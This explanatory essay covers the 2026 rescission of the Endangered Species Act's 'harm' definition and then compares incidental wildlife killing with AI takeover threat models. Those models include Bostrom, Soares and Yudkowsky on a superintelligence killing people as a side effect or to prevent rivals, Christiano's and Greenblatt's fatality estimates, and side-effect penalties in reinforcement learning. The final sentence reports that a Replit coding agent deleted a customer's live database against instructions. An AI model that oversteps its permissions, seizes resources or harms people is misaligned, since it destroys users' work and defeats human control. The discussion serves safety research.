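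Neither lesson fits the Gulf very well. Section 7 had not stopped the drilling, so the exemption was not a response to a law blocking a valuable project. The exemption also received far less scrutiny than Tellico did. The 1979 committee had to compare costs and alternatives before it voted, while the 2026 committee accepted one official's finding that security required an exemption.

The Congressional Research Service raises the possibility of similar security exemptions for fishing, water supply and oil drilling elsewhere. It suggests that Congress could prevent them by defining "national security" or by setting out what the defence secretary has to show.

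## Whether the law forbids killing wildlife by accident

Under the Gulf exemption, an oil company no longer violates the Endangered Species Act if one of its ships accidentally kills a whale. Until September 2026, businesses elsewhere needed permission for accidents like this. That month, the two federal wildlife services told their staff that killing a protected animal breaks the law only if the person responsible meant to act on the animal.

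### What the Act means by take

Section 7 restricts federal agencies, but section 9 applies to everyone. It bans taking endangered animals, and the government can extend the ban to threatened ones. Under the Act, to take an animal means to "harass, harm, pursue, hunt, shoot, wound, kill, trap, capture, or collect" it, or to attempt any of these. Offenders risk fines and prison, and private citizens can sue them, according to National Law Review's *FWS, NMFS Rescind Longstanding 'Harm' Regulatory Definition* (2026). Incidental take results from an otherwise lawful activity but is not the activity's purpose.

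Most of the ten verbs describe what hunters and trappers do. "Harm" is vaguer, and Congress left it undefined. The Fish and Wildlife Service defined it in 1975 and in 1981 narrowed the definition to acts that actually kill or injure wildlife. These could include serious damage to habitat, if it killed or injured animals by disrupting how they feed, breed or shelter. The National Marine Fisheries Service adopted a similar definition in 1999.

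Cutting down a forest was therefore not harm in itself. If owls had nested there and starved because of the clearing, it was.

### Both sides of *Sweet Home*

Landowners, logging companies and families who depended on the timber trade challenged the definition in *Babbitt v. Sweet Home Chapter of Communities for a Great Oregon*. They complained that protecting the northern spotted owl and the red-cockaded woodpecker had cost them money. In 1995 the Supreme Court ruled against them, six to three.

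Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, gave three main reasons:

- In ordinary English, people can harm an animal without attacking it. If "harm" covered only direct attacks, it would add almost nothing to the other nine verbs.
- Congress passed the Act partly to conserve the ecosystems that endangered species depend on.
- In 1982 Congress created permits for take that is "incidental to, and not the purpose of" a lawful activity, which suggests that the ban already covered indirect harm.

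Justice Antonin Scalia dissented. He wrote that taking a wild animal has always meant bringing it under human control by killing or capturing it. The other nine verbs describe things people do to particular animals, so he thought "harm" should too. Congress had dealt with habitat elsewhere in the Act, by restricting federal agencies and by giving the government power to buy land.

Scalia also thought the definition was unfair, because a farmer whose ploughing washed silt into a river could be liable if the silt stopped protected fish from breeding. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who voted with the majority, partly answered this objection by reading the definition to cover only foreseeable death or injury to identifiable animals.

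### How a permit puts a price on harm

Before 1982, a private builder who expected to kill protected animals had no way to get permission. Congress created permits for this that year, basing them on a plan for San Bruno Mountain, near San Francisco. Under the plan, developers would build houses on part of a rare butterfly's habitat and pay to look after the rest.

A permit application goes through four steps:

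1. The applicant writes a habitat conservation plan. It estimates the harm, explains how the applicant will reduce it and make up for the rest, shows where the money will come from and says why less harmful alternatives won't do.
2. The wildlife service publishes the application so that the public can comment.
3. The service checks that the harm is incidental, that the applicant will limit and offset it as far as practicable, and that the funding is adequate. It must also find that the project will not appreciably reduce the species' chances of survival and recovery in the wild.
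4. If the plan passes, the service issues a permit for a certain amount of harm, which it can revoke if the applicant breaks the conditions.

Suppose a developer would earn $5 million by building on 100 hectares where owls hunt. The service asks him to leave 30 hectares uncut and to buy and manage owl habitat elsewhere. The first costs him $1 million in lost sales and the second costs $1.5 million. He still earns $2.5 million, so he goes ahead. Some owls may starve, but the service expects the species to be no worse off.

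The permit works like a charge on an externality, except that no payment can buy permission to endanger the species. The amount depends on the cost of helping other owls, so the owls' inability to pay doesn't affect it.

Permits also cover accidents unrelated to clearing land. In 2025 the railway company BNSF received one for nearly 200 miles of track through grizzly bear habitat in Montana, according to Flathead Beacon's *Federal Memo Would Exempt Accidental Killings from Endangered Species Act* (2026). Companies may have to pay for conservation elsewhere to offset habitat they damage, according to KUNC's *Trump administration seeks to make only intentional killing of endangered animals illegal* (2026).

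### The 2026 rule and memos

On 14 July 2026 the two wildlife services published a rule, *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* (Federal Register, 2026), that repeals their definitions of harm from 14 September without replacing them. Under the rule, permit applicants no longer have to estimate, reduce or make up for damage to habitat. Existing permits remain valid.

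In July the Interior Department said that directly injuring or killing protected wildlife would still be illegal. The rule's preamble said that "harm" requires an act aimed at a particular animal. But on the day the rule took effect, the two services sent their staff identical memos that applied this requirement to every kind of take, including killing.

Brian Nesvik, the director of the Fish and Wildlife Service, wrote in a memo that "felling a tree is not a take of the bats roosting in it" unless the logger cuts it down in order to kill or capture them. Associated Press' *Killing endangered wildlife is legal if they aren't the target* (2026) reports that the memo describes the effect on the bats as indirect and accidental. By the same reasoning, a ship that hits a whale by accident has not taken it.

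The table compares the two readings for someone without a permit.

| What happens | Former reading | Reading in the memos |
|---|---|---|
| A trapper kills an endangered animal for its fur | Take | Take |
| A rancher shoots one to protect his cattle | Take | Take |
| A logger fells a tree and kills the bats in it | Take | Not take |
| A ship hits a whale | Take | Not take |
| Owls starve after a company clears their forest | Take | Not take |

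The distinction in the memos is therefore much the same as Quinn's distinction between direct and indirect agency. The test is whether a person means to act on the animal, so a rancher who shoots a wolf cannot defend himself by saying that he only wanted to save his calves.

Mistakes are harder to classify. Chris Servheen, who coordinated the government's grizzly bear recovery programme for 35 years, told the Flathead Beacon that people who kill protected animals could escape punishment by claiming they didn't mean to. A hunter who mistakes a grizzly for a black bear has still aimed at the animal he kills, so the memo's test would seem to cover him, though it would not cover a driver who hits a grizzly.

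Sandi Snodgrass, a lawyer for developers and energy companies, told the Associated Press that only people who act directly against animals, such as hunters, trappers, anglers and perhaps pesticide users, would now need a permit. The developer in the earlier example could build on all 100 hectares and keep the full $5 million.

### The government's case and the critics' reply

The government relies on Scalia's dissent and on a change in how courts treat federal agencies. Under a doctrine called *Chevron*, judges accepted an agency's interpretation of an unclear law if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to find the best reading of a law themselves. The services argue that in *Sweet Home* the Court found only that their old definition was reasonable, and that Scalia's reading is the best one.

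Supporters of the change add that everyone knew what "take" meant when Congress used it, because its meaning had been settled for centuries in English common law (Pacific Legal Foundation, *Government should stop redefining ‘take’ in Endangered Species Act enforcement*). The Interior Department also presents the change as relief for landowners. Fortozo (2026) reports in *DOJ defends rule rescinding ‘harm’ definition* that ranchers had long complained that the definition of harm interfered with everyday work such as grazing and repairs.

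Critics reply that the majority in *Sweet Home* also relied on the Act's wording, purpose and history. Under *Loper Bright*, earlier decisions based on *Chevron* still count as precedents. The services argue that this doesn't stop an agency from abandoning a definition it now thinks is wrong. O'Connor wrote in 1995 that the agency could narrow its definition later, which helps the government.

The 1982 permits are the hardest point for the government to explain. If take has to be deliberate, it is unclear why anyone would need permission for take that is "not the purpose" of an activity. The July rule gives the example of a fishing crew that catches a protected fish along with the ones it wants. The crew meant to catch fish, though not the protected one, so the permits would still have some use under this reading. But Congress based the permits on a housing development that would destroy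 butterfly habitat, which suggests that it meant them to cover more than cases like the fishing crew's. The services answer that legislative history "is not the law".

The memos are also harder to defend than the rule. Scalia objected mainly to long chains of cause and effect, like the one from a plough to a dead fish. Bats crushed in a falling tree die at once, and "kill" in ordinary English includes killing by accident. The services' regulations still define "harass" to include negligent acts that are likely to injure an animal. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2024) acknowledges in a memo that a court in a polar bear case relied on this definition to reject the idea that harassment requires intent towards the animal.

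Critics make the practical objection that most species are in trouble because of lost habitat. Sandra Zellmer, a law professor at the University of Montana, calls habitat loss the main reason species are listed (Chaney, 2026, *Tweak to Endangered Species Act could allow widespread development*). The services accept that habitat loss is a serious threat but say other parts of the Act deal with it.

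### What section 7 still covers, and the lawsuits

The July rule leaves section 7, the main other part of the Act, unchanged, and courts still enforce that section. On 16 November 2026 a federal court in Hawaii threw out NMFS's approval of a sale of deep-sea mining leases off American Samoa because the agencies had looked only at the early surveys and ignored the mining that might follow, according to Nossaman's *Court Rejects Narrow "Agency Action" Definition Under The ESA* (2026).

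But section 7 doesn't cover private projects that need no federal permit or money. It also protects species rather than individuals, so a project that will kill a few owls can usually go ahead. Before the change, the wildlife service set a limit on those deaths and required measures to reduce them. If the deaths no longer count as "take", it may stop doing both.

Seven lawsuits challenge the July rule: three in northern California, three in western Washington and one in South Carolina. The plaintiffs include conservation groups, Native American tribes and a coalition of 21 state attorneys general. One of the Washington suits now also challenges the memos' reading of "take", according to Mondaq (2026). On 7 October the government asked the courts in California and South Carolina to decide four of the cases in its favour without a trial. News reports since then have not mentioned a decision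 on the rule.

The memos govern what the services' staff enforce, but they don't bind judges. A citizen can still sue a logging company and argue that it has taken the bats. Mondaq's *Rescission Of The "Harm" Rule* (2026) points out that courts might disagree until an appeals court or the Supreme Court settles the question. A future administration could also return to the old reading. Some companies may therefore keep applying for permits they no longer officially need, if the services will still issue them.

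### The same dispute over birds

The government has changed its position several times on whether accidental killing violates the Migratory Bird Treaty Act of 1918. The act makes it a crime to kill most native birds without permission, "by any means or in any manner". It doesn't let citizens sue offenders, so its effect on companies depends heavily on whether the government prosecutes. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, BP pleaded guilty to violating the act and agreed to pay $100 million.

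| Date | What changed | Does the Act forbid accidental killing? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Interior Department opinion under President Obama | Yes |
| December 2017 | New opinion under President Trump | No |
| August 2020 | A federal judge in New York rejects that opinion | Yes |
| January 2021 | Trump administration issues a rule | No |
| October 2021 | Biden administration revokes the rule | Yes |
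| April 2025 | Interior Department restores the December 2017 opinion | No |

Under the position restored in 2025, the law covers only acts directed at birds. Appeals courts disagree. The Second and Tenth Circuits have upheld convictions for accidental killing, but in 2015 the Fifth Circuit overturned the oil company Citgo's conviction over the deaths of birds that had landed in oil in its uncovered tanks in Texas.

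A net over the tank would have kept the birds out without stopping the company from refining oil. After the December 2017 opinion, the Fish and Wildlife Service told its staff not to require companies to make up for accidental deaths under the bird law, so a company had little legal reason to pay for even a net.

The narrow reading is easier to defend for the bird law than for the Endangered Species Act, because the bird law contains nothing like the 1982 provision on incidental take.

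### How well the Act has worked

Defenders of the Endangered Species Act often say that it has saved 99 per cent of the species it protects, and Common Dreams repeats the figure in criticising the memos. A well-known version comes from a 2019 count by Noah Greenwald of the Center for Biological Diversity and his colleagues. They found four species confirmed extinct after gaining protection and another 22 possibly extinct. The Act covers roughly 1,700 species in the United States, so about 0.2 per cent are confirmed extinct, or about 1.5 per cent if the possible extinctions are included.

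The count left out 71 species that nobody had seen since before they were protected, which is fair because the law had no chance to save them. The bigger problem is that most of the survivors might have lasted this long without the law. To allow for this, Greenwald and his colleagues assumed a rate at which unprotected species would have died out, and estimated that the Act had prevented about 291 extinctions, or roughly one for every six listed species. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed rate.

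Critics prefer to count recoveries, and the same study found that 39 species had recovered fully, a little over 2 per cent of the total. This figure makes the Act look worse than it is, because many species already had very small populations when the government listed them, and such populations can take decades to rebuild.

Ferraro, McIntosh and Ospina (2007) made a better comparison by matching listed species with similar unlisted ones. Listed species did better when the government spent substantial money on them, but listing without that money seemed to leave species worse off on average.

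None of these studies isolates the effect of the ban on take. More than half of the listed species in the United States are plants, which the ban doesn't cover. The figures therefore can't show how many animals will die because of the 2026 change.

### Cutting the trees before the woodpeckers come

Listing may have harmed some species by giving landowners a reason to keep them away. The red-cockaded woodpecker of the southeastern United States makes its nest holes in old living pines. Once the birds settled on someone's land, the ban on take could stop the owner from cutting the trees around them.

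Suppose a stand of pines is worth $100,000 today and would be worth $150,000, after allowing for interest, if the owner let it grow for another ten years. He would normally wait. But if there is a 40 per cent chance that woodpeckers will arrive before then and make the timber worthless to him, waiting is worth only $90,000 on average, so he cuts the trees now. Even under the former definition of harm, cutting them was legal as long as he didn't kill or injure any birds.

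Lueck and Michael (2003) tested whether owners in North Carolina did this, using records of more than 1,000 forest plots from 1984 to 1990. Owners were more likely to cut plots near known woodpecker colonies, and the trees they cut there were younger. Zhang (2004) similarly found that landowners who knew or believed that there were woodpeckers within a mile were 25 per cent more likely to cut.

Plots near woodpeckers may differ from other plots in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The studies also concern a bird that needs unusually old trees, so an owner can keep it out by cutting early. Keeping out a bat that roosts in many kinds of tree would be harder.

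The ban on take changed why owners cut their pines as well as when. An owner who used to cut when the price was right, whether or not woodpeckers lived nearby, now cut to keep the birds away. This made him more like the farmer who shoots elephants to protect his maize, although he removed trees the woodpeckers could later have lived in rather than killing the birds.

The 2026 memos remove most of this incentive, because an owner no longer has to fear that woodpeckers will stop him from cutting his timber. They also remove the rule that protected the trees once the birds had moved in. Woodpeckers might gain some young forest that owners would otherwise have cut early, and lose old forest that owners had to leave standing. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

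The government had already found a way to reduce the incentive without giving up the ban. Under safe harbour agreements, which began in North Carolina in 1995, a landowner who promises to look after the woodpeckers already on his land faces no new restrictions if more arrive. The number of woodpecker family groups across the Southeast rose from about 1,500 in the 1970s to about 7,800, and in 2024 the government reclassified the bird from endangered to threatened. The agreements account for only part of the increase, because many of the birds live in public forests and on military bases, where managers drilled nest holes for them and burned the undergrowth to keep the pine woods open.

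## What the treatment of wildlife suggests about advanced AI

A logger who fells a tree where bats live may kill them without being hostile to bats. Some writers expect a superintelligence to kill people in a similar way, by building something where they live.

### Why an indifferent system might destroy people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy, materials and computing power, so even a system with no interest in people would have reason to collect as much of these as it could. He called the result infrastructure profusion, in which the system would turn everything within reach into equipment for its goal. In one of his examples, an AI turns the solar system into computers to test the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture.

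Giving an AI a modest goal may not prevent it from harming people incidentally. Bostrom imagined a system that has to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it keeps building equipment to check its count because it can never be completely certain the count is right. He thought people might die from "habitat destruction" as factories, solar panels and reactors spread across Earth's surface.

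A common objection is that Earth has very little of the solar system's energy, so a superintelligence could mine asteroids and leave people alone. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that it could use both the asteroids and Earth. It would burn Earth's plants and animals for fuel if they yielded more energy than it took to collect them, however much was available elsewhere. Similarly, a landholder with a thousand hectares of crops has reason to clear one more if it is profitable.

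Soares estimated that a square metre of living matter contains about ten times the energy that the same area receives from the sun in a day, though he hadn't rechecked the calculation for years. If he was right, collecting sunlight would yield as much energy in ten days, so burning the living matter would give an AI system only a brief head start.

Soares and Yudkowsky describe a slower process in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to I'd Rather Be Writing's review, fusion plants in this scenario multiply until Earth is too hot for people but not for factories, and the oceans boil away as they are used for coolant.

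A rough calculation shows how this could happen. People use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. Nearly all of this energy ends up as heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it into space, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If fusion plants increased the heat Earth has to lose by a tenth, the planet would warm by roughly 6°C, before any knock-on effects. That would take about 600 times today's energy use, which a system that started from today's level and doubled it every year would reach in just over nine years.

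Waste heat is like the mine's pollution, because the AI system has no use for it and could keep it away from Earth by putting its power plants in space. Covering Earth's surface with factories is more like planting crops on the elephants' land, because the factories need the space that people occupy.

### Killing people to prevent a rival

Soares also gives a reason a superintelligence might kill people deliberately. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and the new one might threaten the first. A system that killed people to prevent this would resemble a farmer who shoots crop-raiding elephants.

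Soares thinks killing people would be easier than watching everyone closely enough to stop them. Carl Shulman, a researcher, disagreed in the comments on Soares's post. He argued that several superintelligent guards for every person would not take many more resources than keeping the person alive, and would take far less than a trillionth of what the system has.

Yudkowsky told the podcast Hard Fork that something powerful and indifferent "tends to wipe you out on purpose or as a side effect", according to Briefly's *Forget woke chatbots*. If a superintelligence were convinced that people would never build a rival, it would lose its reason to kill them on purpose, but it would still have a use for the land under their cities.

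### What it would cost to spare people

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback, gave the strongest reply in a comment on Soares's post. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. He thought keeping Earth livable would slow the AI's expansion, but probably by closer to a month than a year.

A month's delay would lose so little because the system would have billions of years to use what it collects. The main loss would come from the expansion of the universe, which carries distant galaxies out of reach. A spacecraft travelling at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to about 16 billion light years away. Each year of delay shortens that distance by roughly one light year, which shrinks the reachable volume by about one part in 5 billion. A month's delay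 therefore shrinks it by about one part in 60 billion.

Christiano compared the share of resources an AI system would give up by sparing people with what people spend on things they care about only slightly. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and humanity spends far more than that on preserving the environment or helping people it mostly doesn't care about. If sparing people takes that small a share, even a system with a very weak preference for keeping them alive could have more reason to spare them than to kill them, and people would not have to trade with it or bribe it.

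Very weak concern might not protect much, though. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimated that preserving Earth would probably use less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people alive in shelters while industry destroyed the rest of the biosphere would use fewer resources. Scanning their brains and running them as software might use only a trillionth. A system that cared just enough to provide the shelters would leave people much like animals in a zoo, and most other species would lose their habitat.

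### A small share of a very large amount

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that caring slightly about something is different from spending a small share of one's resources on it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of his fruit budget on apples.

Suppose an AI values each person's life at 1 and each star at 1,000. It then values the lives of 8 billion people as much as 8 million stars. If preserving Earth requires giving up one galaxy of 100 billion stars, the AI will let people die, even though one galaxy is a tiny part of what it could reach. But if it sets aside a billionth of its resources for people, however large the total, it could save them.

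Greenblatt answered that he used "slight concern" to mean a willingness to give up that small share. He thinks people often behave this way, since even someone who tries to do the most good probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The commenter replied that such behaviour may be natural for humans but is a poor guide to systems that developers train to maximise a reward. The answer depends on how the system's preferences work, so calculating how much it would give up by sparing people can't settle the question.

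Greenblatt gives three reasons why even a willingness to pay a billionth might fail to save people:

- The system might be impatient, so a month's delay would matter much more to it.
- Several AIs might be racing one another, so one that slowed down could lose a large part of its share.
- The system might never get around to something that mattered so little to it.

The second reason is like open-access fishing. The third is familiar from human organisations, which are seldom good at pursuing tiny goals unrelated to their main work. Many builders would pay a few dollars to save a rare beetle, but they never find out it is there.

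Christiano thought an AI takeover was about as likely as not to involve billions of deaths. AIs at war with one another might take people's resources or refuse to slow down. A weaker AI might kill people to win control. Others might have goals that conflict with human survival, such as turning Earth specifically into a giant data centre. He considered each of these more likely than an AI killing people for their resources because it didn't care about them.

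### Soares's answer

Soares replied that he had written only about systems that don't care about people at all, and that whether an AI might care a little was a separate question. He also expected less fighting than Christiano did, because he thought one AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly.

He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But he thought it might replace people with an improved imitation, much as people who wanted to preserve nature might still end wild animals' suffering. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of conservationists who would remove disease-carrying mosquitoes and painful parasites if they could. Wardens in Africa's early game reserves did something similar when they shot predators.

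The supplement also describes how an AI could give people what they want and still produce a terrible result. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations rather than predictions.

Their examples are good evidence that slight concern may not lead to a good future, but weaker evidence that everyone would die, since people remain alive in several of them. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as death. Greenblatt's estimates of deaths include people whom an AI has changed drastically against their will, so those estimates already cover some of the outcomes that worry Soares.

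### How likely people think this is

The best-known estimates assume different things:

| Who | Estimate | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | About a 50% chance of billions of deaths | AI takes over |
| Greenblatt | About a 25% chance of extinction, with about 50% of people dying on average | AI takes over against its developers' intentions |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Everyone dies | Someone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods |

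The last row is the book's thesis, as quoted in Lawfare. The first two rows are conditional on AI taking over, so they aren't estimates of the overall risk from AI.

Christiano's figure of 50 per cent is easy to confuse with one from another commenter under Soares's post. That commenter gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people after taking over, and later lowered it to about 20 per cent.

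Greenblatt attributes 15 percentage points of his estimated extinction risk to industrial expansion, 4 to AIs that want to kill people or change them drastically, and about 5 to the takeover itself. More than half of the risk he estimates therefore comes from side effects, whereas Christiano ranked indifference last. They disagree less than this suggests, because Greenblatt attributes deaths from an industrial race between AIs to expansion, while Christiano attributes them to conflict.

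Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85 per cent chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either from its own preferences or because others, such as aliens, might reward it for doing so. A commenter on his post put the chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Nobody has data that could show which estimate is right. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, and says moderate disagreements about these numbers shouldn't change what people do about AI.

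### Where the comparison with wildlife breaks down

Humans are the only stronger party in the wildlife record, so it can't be used to estimate how likely advanced AI is to displace or expropriate people. It can help show what has protected wildlife and whether the same things would protect people from AI.

People value some wild animals for their own sake, but this concern may depend on human feelings that a machine would lack. If so, the treatment of wildlife makes people's prospects under advanced AI look too good. On the other hand, people can influence AI in a way that animals never could influence people, because developers train it on human writing and reward it for being helpful. Christiano thinks there are many ways an AI might come to care a little about the civilisation that created it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system's kindness in training is little evidence of what it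 would do once it had far more power.

Human concern for animals has usually been most effective where acting on it required little sacrifice, as with protecting dolphins from tuna nets and creating parks on remote land. That pattern is encouraging if sparing people would take only a billionth of an AI's resources.

But a new superintelligence would build its first factories and power plants on Earth, so for a while Earth would be more like good farmland than a remote mountain valley. Sparing people would take only a small share of the resources the system might eventually obtain, but a system in a hurry could consider it a large sacrifice.

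People share Earth with wildlife and need many of the same things, such as clean water and a moderate climate. The Swiss protected forests to prevent floods, and this also preserved some habitat for animals. Machines don't need to breathe and can tolerate more heat than people can, so an AI that protected its own environment might do nothing for us. On the other hand, a superintelligence could move most of its industry into space, whereas people had only Earth to farm.

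Unlike elephants, people could tell a superintelligence what they need. This would help if the system cared about them slightly but didn't know what would harm them. It might do little to change the system's plans, since villagers who protested against dams often won better terms without stopping construction. The abilities that let people negotiate also let them build a rival AI, so they could seem more dangerous to a superintelligence than elephants do to a farmer.

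Most species have survived living alongside people, and only about 28 per cent of those on the Red List are threatened. This gives limited reason for optimism, since some of the others are safe because people have no use for the places where they live or can't yet exploit them. Bison lost that kind of protection when tanners learned to make strong leather from their hides. Soares argues similarly that people keep cows partly because they can't yet turn the same material into something more useful, and that the number of cows might collapse if laboratories learn to grow meat.

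Perhaps the most important difference is that people are building the stronger party. Wild animals had no influence over what people wanted, but developers can try to make an AI avoid harming things its task doesn't mention.

### Making an AI count its side effects

In the late 2010s, several researchers tried to do this in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. Suppose a designer rewards a robot only for carrying a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot will learn to knock it over whenever that is quicker. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but she can't list everything else the robot might damage.

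The researchers therefore penalised change in general. In simplified form, the program tries to maximise

r − β × d(s, b)

where

- r is the reward for the task;
- s is the state of the world after the program acts;
- b is a baseline, the state to compare it with;
- d(s, b) measures how far s has moved from b;
- β determines how heavily the penalty counts.

Suppose the robot earns 10 for delivering the box and loses 1 for each step. The short route takes 4 steps and breaks the vase, and the long route takes 6 steps. Without a penalty, the short route earns 6 and the long route earns 4, so the robot takes the short one. If the broken vase counts as a change of 1 and β is 3, the short route earns only 3, so the robot takes the long one. Any β above 2 has the same effect. The penalty works like a charge on an externality, except that nobody has to identify the damage in advance.

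One way to measure the change an agent causes is to count the situations it has made harder or impossible to reach, as Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind did in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018). Moving a chair adds little to this count because the agent can move it back, but breaking a vase rules out every future in which the vase is whole. By this measure, extinction would be a particularly serious side effect.

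In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli penalized an agent for actions that changed its ability to pursue other goals. They counted gains as well as losses, so the penalty also discourages an agent from collecting power and resources, which Bostrom feared an agent would do. Turner and others later tested the method in SafeLife, a computer game full of fragile moving patterns. Their agent completed its tasks while avoiding many side effects, even though they based the penalty on only one other goal, chosen at random.

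The difficult part is choosing the baseline, because each obvious choice can lead to bad behaviour:

| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | The agent prevents changes that other people want. In one of Krakovna's examples, it takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it. |
| The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work. It earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken without its help. |
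| The world as it would be if the agent did nothing from this step on | The agent doesn't clean up after itself. It opens a door and has no reason to close it, even if the wind will blow in and break a vase. |

Conservation scientists also have to choose a baseline to judge how much forest a reserve has saved. A bad choice misleads people about the reserve, but an AI whose reward is measured against a bad baseline will learn to exploit it.

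The penalty also applies to good and bad changes alike. Curing a disease would change the world greatly, so a β high enough to prevent disasters might also prevent the cure. An AI with the penalty would offer little protection if another developer built an AI without it, which would be a form of leakage.

Explicit penalties for changing the world are still mostly confined to theory and small experiments. Companies that train chatbots often penalise a model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself, but that penalty measures changes in what the model writes, not in the world. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a version of Turner's penalty in a mathematical design for an AI that people can switch off. The design ranks low impact below obedience and honesty but above success at the task.

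AI companies have also started to put the idea into written instructions for their models. In the September 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI instructs its models to limit side effects and prefer steps that are easy to reverse. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to use special caution before destructive actions. Written instructions avoid the need for a formula, but they work only if the system follows them. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database after he told it not to change anything.
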